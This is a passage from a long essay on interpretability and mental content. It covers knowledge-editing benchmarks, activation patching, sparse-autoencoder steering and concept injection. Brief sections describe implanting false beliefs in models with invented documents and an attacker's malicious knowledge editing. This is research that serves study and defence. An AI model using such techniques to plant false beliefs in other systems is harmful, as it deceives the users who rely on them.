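Meng and colleagues think that the model stores the two directions of a fact separately, from the tower to its city and from the city to the tower, so changing both takes two edits. The model's original belief that the tower was in Paris may also have worked in only one direction. A one-directional edit therefore doesn't show that the edited model never believed the tower was in Rome. A fair test has to compare the inferences the model draws from an edited fact with those it draws from facts it learned in training.

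Testing whether a change spreads also requires deciding which inferences *should* follow. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is unclear whether Paris has a different tower or an empty space, and whether Gustave Eiffel worked in Italy. This is a practical form of the holism problem, because one changed fact leaves many ways of adjusting the others. Benchmarks mostly avoid it by testing consequences that follow in one or two steps.

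### Counting the consequences

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, asked questions that require a chain of facts. In one example, they edited a model so that James Watt created the film *WALL-E* and the University of Glasgow had its headquarters in Beijing. They then asked where the employer of the film's creator was based. The model already knew that Watt worked at Glasgow, so it should have answered "Beijing". They gave the model three wordings of each question and accepted a correct answer to any of them. The table shows their results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, including an extension of ROME called MEMIT that edits several layers:

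| GPT-J | Recalls every fact in the chain | Answers the question directly | Answers it after writing out its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Edited with ROME | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| Edited with MEMIT | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The first row shows that even without an edit, the model usually failed to combine facts that it could recall one at a time, so we shouldn't expect a perfect score on edited facts. But the model did far worse with edited facts than with the original ones. It did better when it wrote out its reasoning, perhaps because it could then recall the edited fact as an answer and read it back as text.

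Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested a wider range of consequences. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. Carminowe's siblings should now include Prince, and the professions of Prince's siblings should include Carminowe's. Carminowe should also be a sibling of "the founder of Paisley Park Records", and of Prince when the question uses Prince's full name. Tyka should still be Prince's sister, and his mother should not change. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the original fact, and only test questions whose underlying facts the model had known before the edit.

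Average scores for the editing methods ranged from 38 to 66 per cent. Accuracy was at least 86.8 per cent when an alias replaced a name. It was much lower for logical consequences, especially when the subject was well known. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones, which have more connections to other facts.

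Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models and found that the model had kept its old answer in only 20.5 to 27 per cent of cases. In the rest, it declined to answer or said something wrong or irrelevant. So the edits had usually disrupted the related inferences without leading the model to the right conclusion. A researcher who checked only whether related answers changed would greatly overestimate how far the new fact had spread.

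The models could often draw the right conclusions when Cohen and colleagues left the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". This method scored more than 10 points higher than ROME on GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher on LLaMA, so limits on the models' ability to reason can't fully explain ROME's poor results.

### When a fact arrives too late

A transformer's layers run in order, so a later step of reasoning can use a fact only if an earlier layer has supplied it. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by making the same kinds of edit at different depths in GPT-J. To say which country contains the world's tallest building, for example, a model has to identify the building as the Burj Khalifa and then identify the country it is in. When the researchers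 edited the first fact in such a chain at layer 5, GPT-J answered 28.3 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 3.3 per cent when they edited it at layer 20.

On a separate set of 100 facts, edits at either layer made the model prefer the new answer at least 94 per cent of the time when it was asked for the fact directly. Asking only for the edited fact would therefore hardly show whether the edited state arrives in time for later steps to use it.

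He and colleagues tried to solve the problem by writing the same fact into six layers. This raised average accuracy on two-step questions to 31.6 per cent, from 16.1 per cent with layer 5 alone. All of the improvement came from questions where they edited the second fact, on which accuracy rose from 3.9 to 39.8 per cent. The correct answer to these questions is the word that the edit promotes. When they edited the first fact, accuracy fell from 28.3 to 23.3 per cent. The six-layer edit also lowered the model's score for answers about similar subjects from 76.3 to 17.0. Some of the apparent gain in reasoning may therefore come from the model giving the edited answer to almost any question, as with Obama and Rome.

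Recent work still finds a gap between recalling an edited fact and reasoning with it. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports this gap for false facts that an attacker might insert, and finds that it is wider in smaller models.

### Swapping the intermediate step

Another approach changes a step in the model's reasoning without changing its stored facts. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model might first identify Texas and then give its capital, Austin. If a pattern of activity inside the model represents Texas at the intermediate step, replacing it with the corresponding pattern for California should change the answer to "Sacramento". Anthropic researchers made this kind of swap in 2025, and the model named the new state's capital.

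This is a better test than amplifying "California" until the model talks about California, because the expected answer, "Sacramento", is a different word. A researcher could make the test stricter by using the same replacement with questions about the governor and the neighbouring states. If the vector stands for California, those answers should change too, but they wouldn't if it merely promotes "Sacramento".

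Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, combines swapping with fact editing. Shi trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on new facts, such as that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan. The models could repeat the new fact 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Shi then asked for something they already knew about the new country, such as who its head of state is. They answered about 30 per cent of 213 such questions correctly, where the correct answer never included the word they had learned to say. The unedited models answered 51 to 54 per cent correctly when the same questions depended on the original facts.

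Shi looked for the cause at the point in the question where the model has processed "the country she is a citizen of". Before training, Qwen2.5's layer 24 vector at that point was closer to the model's representation of the new country than to that of the old one in 23 per cent of questions. After training, this rose to only 38 per cent. The model output "Japan" when asked directly, but its later layers still mostly used the old country.

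Shi then replaced this vector with the one the original model produces when it reads the new country's name in "This is about Japan". Before the replacement, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions was between 21 and 28 per cent across several training methods. The replacement raised it to 54 or 55 per cent in Qwen2.5, and to between 35 and 51 per cent in the other two models. When Shi instead inserted a vector for the old country or an unrelated one, accuracy was at most 20 per cent. The later layers could evidently complete the inference when given a suitable vector.

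This experiment fits a consumer theory of content well. If the consumer is the part of the model that looks up a country's head of state, what the intermediate state represents depends on which country that part uses in the lookup. Asking the model for the person's citizenship engages a different process and can give a different answer.

The diagnosis also led to a better way to teach the models facts. Shi added a term to the training objective that penalises the distance between two vectors:

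$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}$$

Here $h_t(d(s))$ is the edited model's vector at layer $t$ after it processes a description such as "the country of citizenship of" the person $s$, and $e_t(o)$ is the original model's vector when it processes the new country's name. A second term keeps the facts about other people unchanged. With both terms, accuracy on the 213 questions rose to between 62 and 71 per cent, above the models' accuracy with the facts they had originally learned. So edited facts can support inferences as well as learned facts do, at least over two steps.

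### Implanting a belief with documents

Real beliefs affect inferences much more than two steps away. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and tested how far each one spread. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out.

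The study compared three methods. The first stated the false fact in the prompt, as persuasively as possible. The second was AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of ROME. The third trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, including news articles and textbooks, set in a world where the fact was true. AlphaEdit often succeeded with one aspect of a fact but failed to produce a coherent belief. The prompt and the documents both affected the model's oven code and budget estimates, except when the fact was obviously false.

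Slocum and colleagues then challenged the beliefs. They either told the model that its training had included something false or had another model argue against the fact over four turns. The prompted model often gave up the fact, but the model trained on documents usually defended it, citing supporting details from the invented world. When the researchers repeated the training with a reasoning model, letting it reason for longer made almost no difference.

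The documents came from a description that included some of the fact's implications, so the model may have learned some of the tested inferences directly instead of working them out. The method also changes weights throughout the network, so it can't show that any particular unit represents the baking temperature. But it does show how a change of content can spread, and the surgical edits were shallow by comparison. This contrast suggests that a belief's role may depend on many parts of a network, and that changing one part may produce only some of that role.

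### Asking the model what changed

Models can also answer questions about an intervention while it is happening. In *concept injection*, researchers amplify a concept's vector and ask the model whether it notices anything. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 that someone might inject "thoughts" into its activations, then compared trials with and without an injection. When he injected a vector for text in capital letters, the model reported noticing an injected thought and identified what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did this about 20 per cent of the time. Some other models did it less often.

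The value of this figure depends on how often a model reports a thought when there isn't one. If half the trials include an injection and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the proportion of reports that are correct is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + f}$$

If the model never raises a false alarm, every report of an injection is correct. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, 80 per cent of the reports are correct, and with a rate of 20 per cent, the reports are no evidence of injection. Naming the right concept is further evidence, because a model that was guessing would rarely name it.

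The timing of the report also matters, because a model that has already written three sentences about shouting could infer from its own text that something is wrong. Opus 4.1 reported the injection immediately, before it had written any such text, so its report must have depended more directly on its internal state.

The report has two parts, which differ as evidence of what the injected vector represents. Saying "capital letters" may be only another output, like Claude mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, since a vector that promotes words about a topic could produce it whether or not the model used the vector in any other way. Saying that there is an injected thought requires something more, because the vector for capital letters has no obvious connection with talk of injections. But that part of the report would be the same for any concept, so it is evidence that the model can detect a disturbance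 and doesn't help to decide what the disturbance is about.

The report adds something to the vector's known role, because the model used the vector to answer a new kind of question. People can usually say what they are thinking about, and a conceptual-role theorist could count this ability as part of a thought's role. It is a small part, though, and a state can have content without it. Neurons in a person's visual system represent edges although she can't report their activity, so the 80 per cent of injections that went unreported are not evidence that those vectors represented nothing.

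A researcher would learn more from questions that, like Shi's about heads of state, require the model to use the concept instead of repeating its name. She could inject "cat" and ask the model whether the thing it is thinking of lays eggs, or whether it is bigger than a car. Both answers should be "no". The first should change to "yes" when she injects "ostrich", and the second should change to "yes" when she injects "whale".

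### Believing, wanting and supposing

Even if an intervention passes all these tests and the model draws every inference one would expect about war, the model could be predicting a war, planning one or writing a novel about one. Chalmers argues that a list of a system's active concepts leaves out how the concepts combine and what attitude the system has to the resulting proposition. "Kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents *don't kill humans*. And a system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal, although amplifying the relevant states might make either talk about earthquakes.

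Attitudes differ in the pattern of their effects. Chalmers's principle for desire is, roughly, that a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. A belief's effect on action depends on what the system wants, as in the example of the robot looking for a cat. A supposition supports reasoning without guiding action directly. Someone who supposes that it is raining and concludes that the match will be cancelled has learned only that *if* it is raining, the match will be cancelled, so she doesn't throw away her ticket.

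The same robot can illustrate all three attitudes. Take three states with the same content, that the cat is in the kitchen:

| Attitude | Effect on action | Answer to "Where is the cat?" | On seeing the cat in the garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Goes to the kitchen if it wants the cat, and avoids the kitchen if it doesn't | "In the kitchen" | Gives up the belief |
| Desire | Tries to get the cat into the kitchen | Wherever it believes the cat is | Keeps the desire and carries the cat inside |
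| Supposition | None until it stops supposing | Wherever it believes the cat is | Can keep supposing for the sake of argument |

To distinguish the rows, a researcher would have to vary the robot's goals and evidence while she intervenes, because just amplifying the state and counting mentions of cats and kitchens wouldn't separate them. The last column is harder to test, because clamping a state prevents the network from revising it. A clamped belief would persist despite any contrary evidence, so it could look like a desire or a supposition. To see whether the robot would normally give the state up, she would have to set it once and then let the network update it.

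The experiments on implanted facts come close to separating belief from supposition. Cohen and colleagues prompted models to imagine something, and the models drew many of the right conclusions. Slocum and colleagues' prompted model also reasoned from the false fact but often dropped it when challenged, as one would expect of a supposition. Their model trained on documents kept it when challenged, which is closer to belief. But the probe they trained to distinguish implanted falsehoods from truths relied partly on features that are active for hypothetical scenarios. Some implanted facts may therefore have resembled suppositions internally, although the probe may also have detected quirks of the invented documents.

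Some results fit none of the rows. After training on documents that said gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text making the same claim and asked what was wrong with the text, the model correctly identified the law as false. Chalmers allows that belief and desire may be too crude for AI systems and that researchers may need new categories of attitude. A useful category for this model would have to specify in which tasks the model relies on the inverse cube law and in which it rejects the law.

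## What if a unit responds to one thing and causes another?

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that is most active on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. The information principle suggests the label "business competition", and the use principle suggests "war". Phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two themes. The feature seems to be active where a text about competition might turn to the language of war, and it makes that language more likely. A researcher who saw only the activating sentences, or only the amplified outputs, would have missed one of the two themes.

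### Features for social bias

Anthropic ran into this problem soon after the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). Its researchers amplified and suppressed 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics, having labelled each feature from the texts that activated it. They concentrated on steering strengths between −5 and 5 because stronger steering damaged the model's general knowledge.

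Some effects matched the features' labels. Moving a "pro-life and anti-abortion" feature from −5 to 5 increased the model's anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, even though the feature didn't appear to be active in texts about immigration. A feature labelled as about immigration changed those answers by only 3.9 per cent. Another feature, active in discussions of gender bias, raised the model's gender-bias score by 10 per cent and its age-bias score by 13 per cent.

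Anthropic suggests that the concepts behind the features may be correlated. If people who write against abortion also tend to write against immigration, the first feature might represent a conservative author, and "anti-abortion" would be too narrow a label. In that case, the unexpected effect is useful evidence about the feature's content. The gender-bias result is harder to explain this way. The researchers estimated the model's answers from only ten samples per question. They also picked the 29 features by hand, so the results can't show how common such unexpected effects are.

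### Labels from outputs

Researchers usually label features from their inputs because a language model can do the work of describing the activating texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared this with two methods that use outputs. One multiplies the feature's direction $v_f$, after normalising it, by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the model's final vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token:

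$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

The largest entries of $w$ belong to the tokens the feature would promote if its direction reached the end of the model unchanged. The other method amplifies the feature on 32 random passages and finds the tokens whose logits change most, so its results also reflect how the later layers process the direction.

To test a description against inputs, the researchers had a language model use it to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. To test it against outputs, they gave a judge model three sets of texts, one generated while amplifying the feature and two while amplifying other features, and had it pick the set that matched the description. Descriptions drawn from inputs did better on the input test and those drawn from outputs did better on the output test, by as much as 15 to 30 percentage points. Descriptions that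 combined the two usually did best on both tests.

The researchers also compared input and output descriptions by hand for 100 features and found 41 similar pairs. In 23 pairs, the output description was a more general version of the input description. In another 23, the descriptions covered different aspects of the feature that made sense together, such as business and war. The other 13 pairs had no clear connection. In one of these pairs, the feature responded to mentions of notable places, organisations and events but promoted words about self-reflection and purpose. The sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so unrelated pairs may be more common among features in general.

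Output descriptions can also help researchers find inputs that activate a feature. Some features look "dead" because nothing in a researcher's collection of texts activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new inputs using the tokens that such features promote. These inputs activated 62 per cent of the dead features tested in the residual stream, but only 9.1 per cent of those in the feedforward layers. They tried about 1,600 inputs per feature, so some successes may have been luck.

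### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two sides separately. They start from $\ell$, the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most promotes according to the unembedding matrix. If $T$ is the set of tokens on which the feature is most active across many sentences, its input score is the share of them that also belong to $\ell$:

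$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score measures whether amplifying the feature really promotes those 20 tokens. The researchers give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and strongly amplify the feature. They then take whichever token from $\ell$ ranks highest among the model's predictions. If its rank is $r$ and its probability is $p$, in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, then

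$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{untouched}}$$

A score near 1 means that amplification makes one of the 20 tokens almost certain to come next.

Arad and colleagues scored 6,800 features from all layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Very few had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, this pattern was reversed. Features in between tended to score low on both.

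A feature can have one content and still promote different words from those it responds to. Input and output scores compare words, so they can differ greatly for such a feature. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". One would expect this if the feature represents that the current word is "primary" and later layers use it to predict the next word. The output score is close to zero because it measures how much the feature promotes "primary" itself.

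The few features with high scores on both sides often behaved similarly. Amplifying one for "contact" made the model write "lenses", and amplifying one for "mission" made it write "statement". By contrast, a feature in layer 22 has an output score of 0.81 for words like "hair", but none of the tokens that most activate it are among the 20 it promotes. Perhaps it responds to words that often come just before "hair". If so, it could represent that "hair" is likely to come next, which would fit both its causes and its effects.

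The output score helps in choosing which features to amplify. Arad and colleagues counted how many of a feature's 20 tokens appeared in each short continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 when they kept only those with output scores of at least 0.9. Keeping the same number of features at random made no significant difference. But some of the improvement is guaranteed because the score and the count use the same 20 tokens. A better test would have a separate judge decide whether the intended concept appears.

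### Do sparse autoencoders steer badly?

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provided such a test, and sparse autoencoders did poorly on it. It compared ways of making two Gemma 2 models bring a given concept into their answers, using 500 concepts for each of four layers across the two models. A language model rated the answers with the combined score for concept, instruction-following and fluency that Jørgensen and Hansen later adopted. *AxBench* also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher value than a text without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

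| Method | Detecting the concept (0 to 1) | Steering towards it (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained both to detect and to steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
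| Direction of a linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Selecting autoencoder features by how well they detect a concept made detection much better and steering slightly worse. Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which came from an automatic process that favours individual words over more abstract concepts.

Arad and colleagues reran the steering test on Gemma 2 9B. When they kept only features with output scores of at least 0.1, the average score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. They describe the filtered scores as nearly a threefold improvement on the original results, which were 0.191 and 0.140. But their unfiltered scores were already higher than the original ones, perhaps because they used different instructions or because a language model's ratings vary. At layer 31, this initial difference accounts for about three quarters of the improvement.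 Filtering also drops the concepts whose features have low output scores, while the competing methods were tested on all 500.

In their reply of May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen also changed the labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball", and matched each tag to features that were active mainly in posts with that tag. With these labels, steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums but was still worse than prompting. They couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

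Their method also filtered features by output score, but skipping this step made only a modest difference. Labels based on inputs already predicted the features' effects fairly well, which seems to conflict with the finding that high input and output scores rarely go together. The apparent conflict is probably due to the kind of label. A post about baseball usually stays about baseball, so a network trained to predict text should learn to promote baseball words when it detects the topic. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a single word like "primary", which seldom follows itself. We should therefore expect inputs and outputs to suggest the same label more often for topics than for single words.

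The judge may also have missed some successes. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a feature tagged "cavalry", the model's answer introduced a horse, but the judge gave the answer zero on whether it included the concept.

### Does a failure to steer count against representing?

The probes in AxBench detected concepts almost as well as any other method, but adding their directions to the model's activations hardly steered it. The same model could write about those concepts when prompted to, so some of its states must play the right causal role. The failed steering therefore counts at most against the directions the probes found, not against the view that the model represents the concepts.

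A direction can be good for detecting a concept and bad for steering towards it. Suppose that $s$ is the strength of a concept in a text, $n$ is an unrelated property, and two activations are

$$h_1 = s + n, \qquad h_2 = n$$

The best detector subtracts the second from the first, which leaves exactly $s$, so the probe's direction is $(1, -1)$. But when the concept gets stronger, only $h_1$ changes, so the direction to add is $(1, 0)$. If a researcher adds $a$ times the probe's direction instead, the activations become

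$$h_1' = s + n + a = (s + 2a) + (n - a), \qquad h_2' = n - a$$

These are the values the network would have if the concept were stronger by $2a$ and the unrelated property weaker by $a$. The intervention strengthens the concept, but the change in $n$ may ruin the response. Jørgensen and Hansen make a related point about sparse autoencoders. The encoder's function is to detect, so they don't expect its weights to represent concepts cleanly, and they take the decoder's directions as the features.

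Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, count both as parts of a feature. The encoder vector $w_{\text{enc}}$ reads from the residual stream and decides whether the feature is active, and the decoder vector $w_{\text{dec}}$ is what the feature then writes. They compare each with the model's own vocabulary, without running any text through the model:

$$l_E = w_{\text{enc}}W_E^\top, \qquad l_U = \text{FinalNorm}(w_{\text{dec}})\,W_U$$

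Here $W_E$ contains the vectors that the model assigns to incoming tokens. The highest entries of $l_E$ indicate which tokens switch the feature on, and the highest entries of $l_U$ indicate which tokens it promotes. Liu and Deng treat a list as coherent if its top tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. By this standard, about a quarter of Gemma 2's features promote a coherent set of tokens, although the proportion depends on the thresholds. In Llama 3.1 8B, coherent input lists ($l_E$) are common in the early layers and almost disappear after the first third of the model. Coherent output lists ($l_U$) are almost absent at first, but over half of the features in the last layer have one.

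Features without a coherent list of tokens may still have definite effects. Attention heads move information between positions in a text. Each head computes a "query" and a "key" at every position, and a position receives most from the positions whose keys match its query. Liu and Deng found features that strongly influence one of these two vectors in the next layer. Removing a feature that shapes queries changed the head's attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much, depending on the test, as removing a comparable feature active at the same place. For features that shape keys, the ratios were between 9 and 37. In Gemma 2, the features that most influenced attention were disproportionately ones without a coherent list of tokens, although the two groups overlapped considerably. A researcher who amplified such a feature and read the resulting text might find no topic in it, even though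 the next layer uses the feature.

A feature's effect on words can also change with the context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed single features from Gemma 2 2B in up to 64 contexts each and recorded how the logits of all tokens changed. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in context $i$, the average similarity across $n$ contexts is

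$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k}\frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_k}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}$$

$C$ is 1 if the changes always point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. If a feature pushed one way in five contexts and the opposite way in five others, $C$ would be −0.11, which is close to the value for unrelated changes. The researchers therefore tested separately for opposite effects and for effects that vary within a small number of directions.

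They called a feature "value-like" if it helped the model recall a fact, such as which country Paris is in. "Pointer-like" features were consistently active in tasks where the answer depends on the prompt, such as finding an earlier appearance of a random sequence of words and copying the word that followed it. On one task, removing nine pointer-like features together reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing similarly active features left it at 93.6 per cent on average. Yet only three of the 239 pointer-like features they selected (counting a feature again for each task it served) had effects in one steady direction. Another 74 had scattered effects, and 159 fitted none of the patterns tested. Of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data, only 25 had steady effects, but the researchers found simpler structure in about 19 per cent, usually spanning several directions.

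Hoang and colleagues point out that copying "apple" and copying "car" must promote different words. A feature that always helps the model copy would therefore have no consistent effect on which words the model promotes, much as the hidden neuron $H_3$ could push the answer either way while playing the same role. Their results come from one layer of a small model, and the many features they couldn't classify may include some with no constant role.

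So a failure to steer counts against a label only if the label implies that steering should change the model's output. We can reasonably expect such a change for "baseball", but not for "the current word is 'primary'" or "copy the word that came next". If careful interventions on a state changed nothing else in the network, including its attention, a use theorist would have good reason to deny that the state represents anything for the network. Someone who thinks a state's content is determined by the information it carries could still say that it does.

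### Grounds and consequences

Michael Dummett drew a similar contrast for language in *Frege: Philosophy of Language* (1973), between the grounds for asserting a sentence and the consequences of accepting it. Harman's rules for "and" cover both, since the introduction rule gives the grounds and the elimination rules give the consequences. A sentence's grounds and consequences can look quite different without making it ambiguous. Drops on the window are grounds for "it is raining", and taking an umbrella is a consequence of accepting it, but the sentence isn't about windows or umbrellas.

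Dummett thought that the grounds for a statement and its consequences should be in harmony, so that people don't infer more from the statement than its grounds support. One of his examples of disharmony was an insulting word for Germans. People applied it to someone on the grounds that he was German and concluded that he was cruel, so using the word involves a bad inference.

If Dummett is right, different input and output labels needn't conflict. Moving from "primary" to "school", or from business competition to "war", is reasonable for a system that predicts text. The gender-bias feature is closer to the insult in Dummett's example, since a discussion of gender bias doesn't support more biased answers about age. A conceptual-role theorist would look for one content that makes sense of both a feature's grounds and its consequences. There may be no such content for the 13 features whose input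 and output descriptions had no clear connection.

Other theorists would say that one of the labels is wrong. Someone who thinks information fixes content could say that the war feature represents business competition and that the talk of war is just an effect. A consumer theorist would say that the feature represents that "war" is likely to come next, even if the feature is often active when the word doesn't follow, because promoting "war" helps the later layers predict the text only when the word is likely. The frog's signal means food on Millikan's theory for the same reason.

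Millikan could also count such a feature among her "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which describe and direct at once. A honeybee's dance indicates where there is nectar and sends other bees there. A feature that promotes "hair" might describe "hair" as the likely next word and direct the model to write it. One state can easily serve both purposes in a language model, because the model writes by choosing from its own predictions.

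But if researchers counted whatever activates a feature as its descriptive content and whatever it causes as its directive content, every mismatch would disappear and no feature could be in error. In the bees' case, the two contents depend on each other, because following the dance is useful only if there is nectar where it indicates. By that standard, the gender-bias feature's effect on age bias does not count as directive content unless training preserved the feature partly because of that effect.

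A mismatch can also mean that the feature is only part of a vehicle. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered models with 100 features at a time, chosen by how much their activity differed between examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour. When they replaced the lower-ranked half with features picked at random from those ranked 50 to 150, some of the new sets steered better. They think this is because autoencoders split one concept across several similar features, some of which look unimportant judged by their activity. Adding close neighbours of the top features usually gave small improvements. In one of the largest, the success rate for making Llama 2 7B's text less toxic rose from 80.8 to 85.3 per cent. If a concept is split like this, one feature's weak effect is little evidence about whether the model uses the concept.

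A feature may also mix several vehicles. Superposition makes this likely, because amplifying one direction also adds a little to every direction that overlaps with it. The gender-bias feature might have affected age bias because it overlaps with a direction the model uses for age. A researcher could test this by removing the overlap and amplifying what is left. If only gender bias changed, the original feature combined two vehicles. If both still changed, the feature would more plausibly be a single vehicle whose label is too narrow, and "prejudice" might describe it better.

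## When does a change in output mislead about content?

If the gender-bias feature affects age bias only because it overlaps with another direction, that effect is weak evidence of what the feature represents. Interventions can change an output for several reasons unrelated to the unit's content, and overlap is one of them. An intervention can also leave the output unchanged even though the network was relying on the unit. Researchers have found several mechanisms behind these errors, and experiments that can detect most of them.

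### States the network never reaches by itself

Setting the neuron $H_3$ to 300, when it never exceeds 1 on real inputs, puts the network in an extremely unnatural state. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) asked how often ordinary interventions also produce unnatural states. Amplification seems likely to, since some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. Patching can too, because although it uses only values from real inputs, it can combine values that never occur together.

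Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge. If a researcher takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other, she gets $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that some patch of this kind leaves the natural region unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also tested three common methods: adding the difference between two averages, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching a learned subspace. With all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other.

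Some of these divergences are harmless. If the next step multiplies the activations $h$ by a matrix $W$, and $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, so adding $v$ has no effect on later steps. A divergence can also be harmless if later layers respond only to whether a value is positive, because an unusually large positive value then has the same effect as a normal one. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim being made. An unnatural value may be enough to show that a network *can* produce an answer but useless for showing how it usually does.

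Their example of a harmful case is a network that gives the answer A when the score $s$ is above zero and B otherwise:

$$s = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) + \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5) + \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

Each class has two kinds of input. The average A activation minus the average B activation is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and the last two rows show what happens when a researcher adds this vector to the B activations:

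| Activation $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$ | First term | Second term | Third term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind: $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind: $(0, 1, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first kind: $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second kind: $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, after adding: $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, after adding: $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

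The experiment succeeds completely if judged by its outputs, because the network now answers A for both B inputs. But it reaches that answer for the first input through the third term, which is zero on every natural input, so that result is no evidence of how the network recognises A.

The side effects may also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, which the network gives when another quantity is high enough. Without the intervention, no value below 1 produces C, but with the third term active, any value above 0.75 does. A researcher who tested only contexts with values below 0.75 would see only the change from B to A.

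Grant and colleagues try to reduce the problem by penalising a learned intervention for moving activations away from the average of natural ones that have the intended properties. In a synthetic task, this cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. They warn that a small divergence can still activate an otherwise unused pathway. The network may also classify an average differently from the activations that were averaged. In their own example, moving the first altered B activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, the average A activation. Its score is zero, so the network doesn't classify it as A. Copying a whole activation from one real input avoids this, but it also changes everything else that the activation carries.

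### Waking a dormant route

In that network, the added vector opened an unused route by chance. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that researchers who search for a direction with the right effect should expect to find such routes. To patch along a direction $v$ of length one, they compute

$$h' = h + (v^\top h^* - v^\top h)\,v$$

where $h$ is the activation on the current input and $h^*$ is the activation on another input.

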